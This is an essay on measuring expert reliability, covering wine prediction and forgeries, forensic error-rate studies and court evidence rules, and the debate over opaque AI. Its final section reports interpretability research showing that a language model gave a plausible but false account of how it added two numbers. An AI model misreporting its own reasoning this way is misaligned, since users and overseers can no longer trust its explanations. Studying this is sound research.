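The economist Orley Ashenfelter looked for a way to judge a Bordeaux vintage without tasting it. The red wines need years to mature, and young ones can be unpleasant to drink, but the weather is known by the harvest. Ashenfelter compared the weather from 1952 to 1980 with the later auction prices of the wines. A well-known version of his equation is

ln *P* = constant + 0.616*T* + 0.00117*W* − 0.00386*H* + 0.0238*A*.

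*P* is the average price of the vintage relative to the 1961 vintage, *T* the average temperature from April to September in degrees Celsius, *W* the previous winter's rain in millimetres, *H* the rain in August and September, and *A* the wine's age in years. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the price, one extra degree multiplies the price by *e*^0.616, or about 1.85, and an extra 100 millimetres of rain in August and September cuts it by about 32%. The weather and the wine's age accounted for about 83% of the variation between vintages.

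Many tasters were scornful. The American critic Robert Parker compared Ashenfelter to a film critic who reviews a film from its cast and director without seeing it. This objection is fair when the equation is applied to an individual wine, because it cannot identify a château that made poor wine in a good year, but weaker when the equation predicts the average for a vintage. Buyers of mature wine at auction can rely on years of other people's experience of drinking it, whereas a critic tasting from the barrel has to guess how the wine will develop.

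Price is also an imperfect measure of quality, since famous critics and fashion can influence it. Ashenfelter fitted four factors to only 27 vintages, so the equation may describe those years better than it predicts new ones, especially if summers become hotter than any in his data. Like the formulas tested against clinicians, the equation at least gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same. UC Davis reports that Ashenfelter presented newer work on fruit quality in 2026 but acknowledged that the sensory side of wine judging is harder to measure.

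### Naming the wine

Some tasters can identify wines remarkably well. A reader's comment on Wine Gourd quotes a 1988 Los Angeles Times story about a dinner where a dozen experts tried to name a mystery red. After 15 minutes they had agreed only that it was not American and was older than 1935. Then Darrell Corti, a Sacramento grocer, named the wine and, after hesitating between 1928 and 1929, correctly chose 1928. People retell such successes far more often than wrong guesses, so the story does not show how often Corti was right.

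Professional examinations provide better evidence. Candidates for Master of Wine taste 36 wines blind in three papers of 12. They must identify details such as the grape, origin and production method, and assess the quality. Candidates for Master Sommelier, a qualification for people who serve wine in restaurants, have 25 minutes to describe and identify six wines aloud. Both qualifications also have other parts, including theory. Six of the 21 candidates passed the first Master of Wine examination in 1953, and the usual estimate of the pass rate for both qualifications today is roughly one in ten.

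The organisers of these examinations know which wines they poured, and the candidates do not. This is a better reason to trust the examinations than a low pass rate, which a lottery could also have. But examiners also give marks for descriptions and reasoning, where the right answer is less clear, and six wines are a small sample. If a pass required five correct identifications out of six, a candidate who could identify 70% of wines would pass 42% of the time and have an 80% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

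In September 2018 the Court of Master Sommeliers, Americas, announced 24 new Masters, an unusually large number. A month later it annulled the tasting results of 23 of them because an examiner had disclosed confidential information about the wines. The other candidate kept his title because he had passed the tasting in an earlier year. The Court made public no evidence that all 23 had received the information, but it could no longer tell who had identified the wines by taste.

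It offered the candidates another examination, and only a minority of those who took it that December passed. The others had not necessarily cheated the first time, because when few people pass an examination, some of those who do will have had a good day or familiar wines, and will do worse the next time.

### Thomas Jefferson's wine

An examiner can buy a wine from a reliable merchant, but the buyer of a very old bottle may have nothing trustworthy to compare it with. In December 1985 Christie's in London sold a bottle of 1787 Lafite engraved with Thomas Jefferson's initials. It fetched £105,000, then a record, according to the podcast Wine Blast. The German collector Hardy Rodenstock said it came from a sealed cellar in Paris. Researchers at Monticello, Jefferson's home, had already pointed out that Jefferson recorded his purchases compulsively and had no record of these bottles. Michael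 Broadbent, the head of Christie's wine department, still thought the evidence favoured the bottle, according to New York Journal of Books' *The Billionaire's Vinegar*.

Tasting other bottles from the supposed cellar did not settle whether the wine was genuine. The World of Fine Wine reports that a 1787 Margaux was drinkable, but a 1784 Lafite was oxidised and undrinkable. Either result could come from a genuine bottle or a fake. Hardly anyone had tasted an authentic wine of that age, and genuine bottles vary with the quality of their corks and the cellars they were kept in.

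The American collector William Koch paid $500,000 for four of the bottles. When he learned that nobody could verify their origin, he spent $1 million on investigations and legal action, according to Dr. Vino's *The Jefferson bottles*. His experts concluded that someone had engraved the initials with a modern power tool. Benjamin Wallace, who wrote a book about the case, told Wine Blast that one investigation found empty old bottles and a stack of blank labels in a basement. Rodenstock never revealed the address of the Paris cellar.

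Records also helped expose Rudy Kurniawan, a California collector known for his excellent palate. He sold millions of dollars' worth of old Burgundy and Bordeaux, and served rare bottles to experienced collectors. In 2008 the Burgundy winemaker Laurent Ponsot noticed that a New York auction was offering his family's Clos Saint-Denis from vintages between 1945 and 1971. The family did not make that wine until the 1980s, so he could tell the bottles were fake without tasting them. In 2012 federal agents searched Kurniawan's house and found thousands of labels, as well as corks and bottles he was preparing. A jury convicted him in 2013.

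Kurniawan blended wines to imitate the taste of old ones, which partly explains why his customers were fooled. They also saw a famous label before tasting, and could attribute a strange flavour to the bottle's age.

### Testing through the glass

Nuclear tests and accidents have spread radioactive caesium-137 through the atmosphere, and some of it ends up in grapes. Its gamma rays pass through glass, so a laboratory can detect it without opening the bottle. Pravikoff and Hubert (2018) explain in *Dating of wines with cesium-137* that wine made before 1952 cannot contain any. Finding caesium-137 in a supposed 1787 Lafite would therefore prove that at least some of the wine was modern.

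The amounts of caesium are tiny. *Detection of Radioactivity* describes a fake that spent six days in a lead-shielded chamber. The detector recorded 330 more gamma rays than expected at the energy typical of caesium, or about one extra every 26 minutes.

A bottle without detectable caesium may still be fake. Pravikoff and Hubert say the method can date vintages only between 1952 and 2000, so a forger might escape detection by using very old or very recent wine. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, and a wine from 1963 now has less than a quarter of its original amount. Patrick Radden Keefe reported in The New Yorker in 2007 that Hubert had found no caesium in Koch's Jefferson wine. This ruled out the years of heavy fallout but left about a century and a half of possible dates, which is why the engraving mattered. Pravikoff and Hubert also recommend analysing the elements in the glass,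 which can show that a bottle is the wrong age even if the wine passes the caesium test.

Newer methods try to recognise a particular wine. In *Through the bottle authentication of red wine using near-IR fluorescence spectroscopy* (2026), Kritzinger, Mouthaan and colleagues shone an infrared laser into 20 unopened bottles of Australian red wine. Compounds in the wine absorb the laser light and give off light in a pattern that differs from wine to wine. Green glass also glows, so the team shaped the beam into a hollow cone that formed a ring on the glass and came to a point inside the wine. They collected the wine's light through the dark centre of the ring.

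The researchers took ten measurements around each bottle, trained a program on 40% of the measurements and tested it on the rest. It identified all 20 wines correctly. But the training and test measurements came from the same bottles, so this result does not show that the program would recognise another bottle of the same wine. In a harder test, they poured each of six wines into six different bottles, trained the program on measurements through one bottle and tested it on the other five. It was right 96.7% of the time, so it was mostly responding to the wine and not the glass.

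*Through-bottle spectroscopy as a tool for quality control and anti-counterfeiting* (2026) describes a similar method for brandy and cognac. Changing the bottle made no significant difference to the main measurement, and samples of the youngest grade grouped by year of production.

Neither result is an error rate for detecting forgeries. The wine program could only choose among wines it had already measured, so it would have labeled a counterfeit as one of them unless the researchers had added a way to reject unknown wines. A fair test would include separate genuine bottles, stored in different cellars, and imitations made to deceive. Producers could help by measuring each new vintage at bottling, though they would also have to learn how the pattern changes with age. This would not help with a 1787 Lafite, because there is no trustworthy bottle to measure.

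## Courts ask experts for error rates, 1993 to 2026

Before 1993, American judges seldom asked how often expert witnesses were wrong, even though an expert's mistake could send someone to prison. That year, the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider error rates. Researchers later measured them for fingerprint and firearms examiners, who match patterns largely by eye. Most of the measured rates are low, but they depend on who takes the test, how hard it is and how the researchers count "inconclusive" answers.

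### From acceptance to testing

For many years, a judge deciding whether a forensic examiner could testify looked mainly at the examiner's training and experience. Courts assumed that these credentials predicted accuracy, according to *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026). *Frye v. United States* (1923) added a test for the method, which had to be generally accepted in its scientific field. In that case, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to admit an early lie detector that relied on blood pressure, because physiologists and psychologists had not accepted it. The test relies on peer judgement, so the result depends on which peers the judge asks, and people who earn their living from a method usually accept it.

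*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) ended the *Frye* test in federal courts, though New York and several other states still use it. Two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects, and the lower courts had excluded their experts because their methods were not generally accepted. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony, required the judge to check that scientific testimony was reliable. It suggested asking whether anyone had tested the method, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it gave wrong answers, and whether any standards controlled its use. General acceptance still counted but was no longer required.

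In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals he had handled at work. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide, and need not accept a connection that rests only on the expert's word. It also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so two judges' opposite rulings on the same method can both stand.

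*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on skill or experience instead of science. After a tyre burst and killed a passenger, an analyst named Dennis Carlson examined it by sight and touch and blamed a defect. His method was to look for four signs of misuse and conclude that a tyre was defective unless he found at least two. This tyre was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures. Carlson could not tell from his inspection whether it had travelled more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000, yet he claimed he could tell from subtler marks that misuse had not caused the failure.

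The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the expert's testimony. It said that judges could ask how often an engineer's experience-based method had given wrong results, and that general acceptance within a field did not show a method was reliable if the field was unreliable, as with astrology. For a perfume tester able to distinguish 140 odours at a sniff, it suggested asking whether others in the trade would recognise his preparation as acceptable, but a blind test with 140 numbered bottles would be more informative.

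### The witness who relies on experience

Rule 702 changed in 2000 to reflect these decisions. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts the rules, quotes a note published with the new version. The note requires witnesses who rely mainly on experience to explain how their experience leads to their conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis for that conclusion, and how they applied it reliably to the facts.

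This check examines the expert's process by asking for reasons. It can expose a conclusion that does not follow from the facts, as Carlson's apparently did not. But a judge cannot learn from it how often the witness is right. A chick sexer who is right 98% of the time might fail it, while one of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could pass by praising the knit of the stockings.

Many courts kept leaving the requirements of Rule 702 to the jury, although the judge was supposed to decide first whether they were met. A 2023 amendment therefore stated that the party calling an expert must convince the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. It also required the expert's opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts. The rule still does not require an error rate.

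In January 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, ruled in *United States v. Llera Plaza* that fingerprint examiners could not tell the jury that two prints matched, partly because nobody had properly tested how often examiners were wrong. He reversed himself two months later, after the FBI showed him its examiners' nearly perfect results on internal tests. A former Scotland Yard examiner said of the tests, "If I gave my experts these tests, they'd fall about laughing." Pollak accepted that they were less demanding than they should be, but he had seen no evidence that the FBI's error rate was too high.

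The experts could not supply an error rate either. Some had claimed that fingerprinting was "infallible" or had a "zero error rate", according to *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey of 183 forensic examiners in various disciplines. Some thought false positives were impossible, while others put the rate for pattern evidence as high as one in two. When asked, 79% of the examiners could not name a source for their estimates.

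### Treating the examiner as a black box

Casework cannot easily provide an error rate, because nobody knows for certain who left a print or fired a bullet. The drug dog's field records in *Florida v. Harris* had a similar problem. In a black-box study, examiners compare pairs whose origin the researchers know, and the researchers count the wrong answers. Aggadi, Zeller and Busey explain in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* (2024) that researchers can measure accuracy this way without knowing in detail how the examiner decides.

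This suits fingerprint examiners because they use no fixed numerical standard. They compare a latent print, a mark from a crime scene that is often smudged, with a clear print from a known person. Ulery and colleagues (2012) explain in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* that examiners rely on their expertise to judge whether they have enough information to decide. They can then conclude that the same finger made both prints, exclude that person, or call the comparison inconclusive.

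In 2011 Bradford Ulery and colleagues published the first large study of fingerprint examiners' accuracy. Each of 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints, drawn from a pool of 744 pairs. To make the test harder, the researchers searched an FBI database for similar-looking prints from different people. Examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, a false positive rate of about 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person, and 85% of examiners made this mistake at least once.

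Examiners apparently demand stronger evidence before declaring a match than before ruling one out. A later study of 226 examiners found the same pattern with palm prints. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* gives the study's false positive rate as 0.7% and its false negative rate as 9.5%. Caution about declaring a match is understandable, because a wrong match may lead to an innocent person's conviction. But a wrong exclusion can also do harm, by clearing the culprit and leaving the police to suspect somebody else.

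Seven months after the fingerprint study, the researchers gave 72 of the examiners 25 of their earlier pairs again. The examiners repeated about nine in ten of their matches and exclusions, and most of the decisions they changed became "inconclusive". They repeated 30% of their false negatives and none of their false positives, though the retest included only four false positives. They were far more consistent than the wine judges Hodgson studied, and because the correct answers were known, the researchers could tell that the examiners were not just repeating errors.

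In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised Barack Obama, made black-box studies the main test of methods that depend on an examiner's judgement. PCAST reasoned that nobody can validate a procedure step by step if it is in the examiner's head, so researchers can only measure how often it gives the right answer. PCAST did not accept experience, professional certificates or agreement among colleagues as substitutes for these studies. It also wanted more than one study, by different groups, before courts accepted a method as scientifically valid.

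Fingerprint examination passed PCAST's review, but PCAST warned that mistakes were probably more common than jurors expected. Allowing for chance, it estimated that the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on the FBI-supported study and 1 in 18 based on a Miami study, in which many of the mistakes may have been clerical. Bite-mark analysis failed. Examiners could not consistently agree even on whether an injury was a human bite, and PCAST advised the government against spending much money on trying to make the method reliable.

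Firearms examiners compare the fine marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. In most of the studies they relied on, every test bullet came from one of the guns supplied, so an examiner could match the easy ones first and work out the rest by elimination. PCAST found only one suitably designed study, by the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, and concluded that one was not enough to validate firearms analysis. The Justice Department later rejected the idea that only black-box studies could validate such methods. Firearms examiners replied that PCAST had ignored decades of other research.

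The FBI ran another study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), in which 173 volunteer examiners made 8,640 comparisons. The estimated false positive rates were 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, but the true rates could plausibly have been as high as 1.42% and 1.57%. A small number of examiners made most of the mistakes.

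The Ames study shows why this last finding matters to a court. Its 218 examiners each compared ten pairs of cartridge cases from different guns, and the false positive rate was about 1%. But five examiners made 20 of the 22 mistakes. They were wrong in 40% of these comparisons, while the other 213 were wrong in about 0.1%. A defendant needs to know which kind of examiner is testifying, because the 1% average describes neither group.

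### How to count "inconclusive"

An examiner who answered "inconclusive" to every question would never make a false identification. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to count inconclusive answers as correct, count them as wrong, or leave them out. This choice can change the error rate more than any difference in skill between examiners.

A commercial test from 2023 is an extreme example. Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), which sells proficiency tests to forensic laboratories, asked examiners whether a gun had fired any of four bullets. It had fired none. One bullet came from an obviously different type of gun, and the other three came from a single gun that left more similar marks. Scurich and Albright report that, for the three harder bullets, examiners gave 161 false identifications, 272 correct eliminations and 407 inconclusive answers. The error rates below use these counts.

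| Inconclusive answers | Error rate, three harder bullets | Error rate, all four bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 161 of 840 (19.2%) | 162 of 1,119 (14.5%) |
| Excluded | 161 of 433 (37.2%) | 162 of 709 (22.8%) |
| Counted as wrong | 568 of 840 (67.6%) | 572 of 1,119 (51.1%) |

The bottom row shows how often examiners failed to give the right answer. It is not a false positive rate, because it includes answers of "inconclusive," which accuse no one. The last column shows that adding a single easy bullet lowers every rate. The 840 answers also contain less information than 840 independent answers would, because the three bullets came from the same gun, and an examiner misled by one was likely to be misled by the others.

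Researchers have argued about the same choice in studies with much lower error rates. In a handwriting study, 86 examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers, and in 114 of them (3.1%) wrongly concluded that the same person had written the samples. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objects that this calculation in effect counts inconclusive answers as correct, and that leaving them out raises the rate to 3.6%. Kukucka also objects that the researchers counted only definite wrong answers as errors, so a mistaken "probably" did not count.

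Many examiners reply that "inconclusive" is the right answer when the marks are too poor to support a conclusion. Some laboratories also forbid them to eliminate a gun of the right type based on fine marks alone. These are good reasons not to count every inconclusive answer as a mistake, but not every one is correct. If most examiners can tell that two bullets came from different guns, an examiner who cannot has missed something visible.

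Another approach avoids the choice by asking how much each answer should change a juror's mind. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* describes an argument by Swofford and colleagues that jurors and judges need likelihood ratios instead of error rates. A likelihood ratio compares how often examiners give an answer when the same gun fired both items and when different guns did. The Ames examiners gave these answers:

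| Answer | Same gun (1,090 comparisons) | Different guns (2,178 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,075 (98.6%) | 22 (1.0%) |
| Inconclusive | 11 (1.0%) | 735 (33.7%) |
| Elimination | 4 (0.4%) | 1,421 (65.2%) |

An identification was about 98 times as likely when the cartridge cases came from the same gun as when they came from different guns. An inconclusive answer was about 33 times as likely when the guns were different, so in this study it was fairly strong evidence for the defence, though a jury would probably take "inconclusive" to mean that the examiner had learned nothing. These ratios are averages, and would mislead a jury if the witness was one of the five examiners who made nearly all the mistakes. They could also change if the cartridge cases were more damaged than those in the study.

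### Volunteers, easy cases and knowing it is a test

Good examiners may be more willing than poor ones to volunteer for a study, which would make the profession look more accurate than it is. But volunteers may also take less care than they would in a criminal case, where more is at stake, and so make more errors than usual. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without testing examiners who did not volunteer.

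Laboratories must regularly test their examiners' proficiency to keep their accreditation. But error rates on the CTS firearms tests are usually 1% or less, and Scurich and Albright quote the company's president as saying he had been under "commercial pressure to make proficiency tests easier". CTS says its tests do not establish error rates for the profession, but examiners still cite their perfect scores in court.

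The results of the 2023 test were therefore a shock. About 22% of the examiners made at least one false identification. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners set up a committee, which ruled out swapped samples and accepted that the examiners had made real mistakes. Of the several examiners it spoke to, some had let irrelevant information or expectations influence them, some had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive answers and guessed, and some had treated a lack of disagreement between the marks as proof of a match. The committee recommended changes to the test and better training.

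Scurich and Albright welcome the inquiry but think it blamed individuals too much. They argue that a useful test would include items of varying difficulty, count every answer, and give all examiners equally clear material. These demands are reasonable, but they also limit what the 2023 result can show. If CTS tests measure skill poorly when nearly everyone passes, one bad result on an unusually hard set of bullets does not reliably show how often examiners are wrong in casework.

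In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center began slipping invented firearms cases into its examiners' ordinary work to find out how they behave when they do not know they are being tested. In the 51 cases that Neuman and colleagues reported on in 2022, the examiners made no false identifications or false eliminations, but they answered "inconclusive" in 40% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. This is encouraging about false accusations, at least in one laboratory that was willing to test itself. It also means that how inconclusive answers are treated matters as much in real work as in volunteer studies.

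Examiners also point out that in casework a colleague checks an identification before it reaches court, whereas most black-box studies measure one person working alone. In Ulery's 2011 study, a second independent examiner would have caught every false positive. But in casework the second examiner often knows what the first one decided. In 2004, after a database search, the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two colleagues of the first examiner confirmed the match, and so did an expert appointed by the court, before the Spanish police identified someone else. Scurich and Albright want laboratories to abandon such non-blind checks because they look like independent second opinions but are not.

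### A proposed rule for machine evidence

Software now gives opinions that once came only from experts, such as whether two photographs show the same face. If an expert relies on the software, Rule 702 applies and the judge can ask whether it is reliable. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York state case, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a calculation of damages but could not remember what he had asked it. The court tested Copilot much as Hodgson had tested wine judges, by repeating the same question, and got a different figure each time. It found no evidence that Copilot was reliable.

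The rules are less clear when no expert testifies. No federal rule squarely forbids a police officer from telling the jury that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit, an example given by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, whose article is the subject of Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

A simpler form of such evidence has already led to a conviction. Papers for a meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describe *United States v. Gafford* (2025), in which a woman put an Apple tracking device in an envelope, posted it to herself and traced it to the home of the man accused of stealing her mail. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tested it once by posting it to her brother. An appeals court accepted the evidence under a rule about authenticity, which has a lower standard than Rule 702. One successful test is very little evidence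 of reliability by itself, but millions of other people had used the same kind of device.

The committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same opinion from a witness. A judge could admit the evidence only if it met the standards for expert testimony: it must be helpful, rest on sufficient data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. An early version, reported by Law360, exempted "basic scientific instruments", and the published version changed "basic" to "simple".

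The main argument for the rule is that a party should not be able to avoid Rule 702 by not calling an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule for this reason, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

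Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered machine-generated evidence and that the problem was speculative. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) feared that the proposed rule would encourage unreliable evidence instead of keeping it out. A written statement for a hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued that machines needed their own standards, because Rule 702 was written in "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". Most commenters also found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

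They also disagreed about whether a party should always have to call an expert to show that the software was reliable. Some thought so, while others said unbiased validation tests could be enough. The committee's revised draft, now limited to artificial intelligence, ordinarily requires an expert but lets the judge rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. It also requires the party to notify the other side in advance.

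The draft note that accompanies it says that when nobody can explain a system, the judge should usually find that the system's reliability has not been shown. But a party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by proving, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The 2000 note on human experience mentions no such alternative to an explanation. Under the draft, judges should also ask whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether people independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether the other side could get access to it. The firearms studies show why each question matters, since an easy test designed by an interested party can make almost any method look accurate.

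On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to hear from technical experts before putting the revised draft out for another round of comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee planned an October symposium to consider whether the rule was needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a party that presents an AI system's opinion through someone who only operated the system may have to meet only the lower standard for authenticity.

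## Must an opaque AI explain itself? The debate since 2015

The draft note on machine evidence would sometimes accept a low error rate in place of an explanation. Doctors, philosophers and computer scientists have argued for about a decade over whether a low error rate is an adequate substitute. Much of the debate has been about medicine, where a program may read a scan better than a doctor but give no reasons. Newer models can give reasons in fluent English, but those reasons may not be true.

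### Why the makers cannot trace a decision

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. Nobody chooses the weights. A computer sets them during training by running the network on examples, such as photographs of retinas that doctors have labelled as healthy or diseased, and adjusting the weights slightly each time to reduce the errors. Developers can inspect every weight, but the weights have no labels, and a single decision depends on a vast number of them. Thompson, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), a team at the AI company Anthropic, describe a model's output as the result of steps spread across many units. Müller (2020) points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that programmers therefore do not really know which patterns in the data a network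 uses. Wood and Rebera (2026) add in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version.

### Aspirin before its explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that accuracy should usually come before explanation in medicine. On London's account, people expect experts to give reasons because they are thinking of someone like a structural engineer, who understands a bridge's loads and materials well enough to explain why it will stand. But doctors often discover that a treatment works long before anyone knows why. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before researchers understood how it relieved pain. They have used lithium for decades to stabilise patients' moods, although its mechanism is still uncertain.

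London next argued that a plausible theory can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. Those who received the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than those who did not, so the researchers stopped the trial early.

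Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too. Many patients are older than the people in clinical trials or have several diseases at once, so doctors have to adjust the treatments that trials support. They may be unable to say what they based an adjustment on, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently.

London concluded that a hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it is simpler puts patients at risk. Unless there is evidence of a benefit that makes up for this risk, a blanket preference for simpler systems is, in London's words, "a lethal prejudice". London also argued that hospitals should use even an accurate system only for the specific tasks on which researchers have tested it, compare it with ordinary care in trials that follow patients, and keep checking it afterwards.

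The comparison with drugs supports these conditions as much as it supports the use of opaque AI. Doctors came to trust lithium because of its effects on patients, and London notes that about half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail there. A program that has done well only on stored records has not passed an equivalent test. A developer may also replace a model after its trial, whereas lithium remains the same substance.

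Also in 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people may be holding machines to a double standard. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports their point that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. It is hard to defend a hospital that accepts a consultant's unexplained hunch but rejects a more accurate program for giving no reasons. Hatherley and colleagues consider this a powerful reply to anyone who would ban opaque systems altogether, but add that it leaves open whether an understandable system is better when one is available. The double standard could also be a reason to test doctors more strictly.

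### The patients with asthma

People who distrust opaque models often cite an example that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015. A neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as safer than average. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. Like Clever Hans, the network got right answers from a cue its users had not intended. Researchers noticed because a simpler model trained on the same records had produced a readable rule linking asthma to lower risk.

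Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma. It would kill 15% of patients with asthma under ordinary care, but it kills only 5% of them because hospitals send them to intensive care. The records will show the 5% death rate, and a network that predicts 5% will do well when researchers test it on more records from the same hospitals. But if doctors rely on that prediction and give asthma patients ordinary care instead, 15% will die, three times the predicted rate.

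Caruana and colleagues preferred a model whose parts doctors could read and correct. London replied that the network was not biased, because it correctly predicted the risk of death under standard care. Doctors could use it to find patients who needed more than standard care. They would be wrong to use it to judge how dangerous the disease was without treatment, because every patient in the records had received some care. Correcting the figure for asthma would leave the same problem in the rest of the model. London proposed testing the network on the exact decision doctors wanted to use it for.

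London is right about the cause of the problem, but researchers found the danger by reading the simpler model, before anyone had acted on the prediction. A trial that withheld intensive care from apparently low-risk patients would probably have revealed it too, but perhaps only after some of them had died. Readable models are therefore useful even to someone who agrees with London, because they can show which tests are needed and which would be too dangerous to run.

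### From accurate advice to healthier patients

Hatherley and colleagues object that accurate predictions do not automatically make patients healthier. A program that reads scans can help a patient only if a doctor uses its advice well. Experts often reject a program's advice after seeing it make even a minor mistake, although following the advice would give better results overall. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and it is more common when people find a program opaque.

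Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80% of cases, an opaque program in 90% and an understandable one in 87%. If doctors follow the opaque program in half of cases, chosen without regard to who is right, they will be right about 85% of the time. If they follow the understandable program in nine cases out of ten, they will be right about 86% of the time, so the less accurate program gives slightly better results. The advantage depends on how much more willing doctors are to follow a program they understand, which a hospital would have to measure.

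Some doctors may also value an explanation more than a small gain in accuracy. Some pathologists told Carrie Cai and colleagues that they wanted a program only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge for themselves, so they might want to know why it had picked each one. Patients may have different priorities. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put explanation before accuracy in health care than in other fields.

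The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubts that hospitals have to choose between accuracy and readability. She argues that simple models can match neural networks when the data consist of meaningful items, as medical records often do. Developers who can read a model can also find mistakes in the data and improve the next version. Rudin and Joanna Radin cite Caruana's work, among other studies, as evidence that readable models can perform about as well as opaque ones. Rudin would keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions unless someone had shown that no readable model could be as accurate. This demand is reasonable for a model that predicts deaths from a table of test results, but it is less useful for general-purpose language models, because nobody has built a simple model that can do the same work.

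London disagrees with Hatherley and colleagues more about what to assume before there is evidence than about the evidence itself. Both accept that accuracy on stored cases is not enough. A trial comparing patients whose doctors used opaque systems with patients whose doctors used interpretable ones would do much to settle the argument for the task it tested.

### Explanations added afterwards

Some developers keep the opaque model and add a second program to explain its decisions, for example by highlighting the part of an image that most influenced the result or by showing the doctor a similar earlier case. Hatherley and colleagues object that such explanations only approximate what the model computed, so doctors have to worry about two programs instead of one. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch on a breast scan learns that the patch mattered, but not why it counted as a sign of cancer.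 Even an accurate account of how a model reached its decision does not show that the decision was good. An engineer, a doctor and a patient may also need different explanations.

The Hastings Center Report article *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that approximations can still help people understand how a system behaves, help doctors justify their decisions, and make teams of doctors and AI more accurate. Researchers can test the accuracy claim by giving doctors the same cases and AI advice with and without explanations. The test would need enough cases in which the AI is wrong, because explanations that only make doctors more trusting will improve decisions when the AI is right and worsen them when it is wrong.

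### When a model describes its own reasoning

Users can ask a language model how it got an answer. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared one such explanation from Claude 3.5 Haiku with the calculation inside the model. Following the approach that Thompson and colleagues describe, they first identified "features", the interpretable building blocks of the model's computations, and then worked out how the features affect one another.

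When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the total. Another computed the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9 = 15. Together these are enough to give the answer. If the total is between 88 and 97, for example, it can only be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

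The model had probably learned to describe addition from people's explanations, and had learned to add separately, by training on text that contained sums. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it gave a plausible explanation that did not match the real cause. The answer was right and the school method does produce it, so a user who checked the answer and the explanation would have found nothing wrong.

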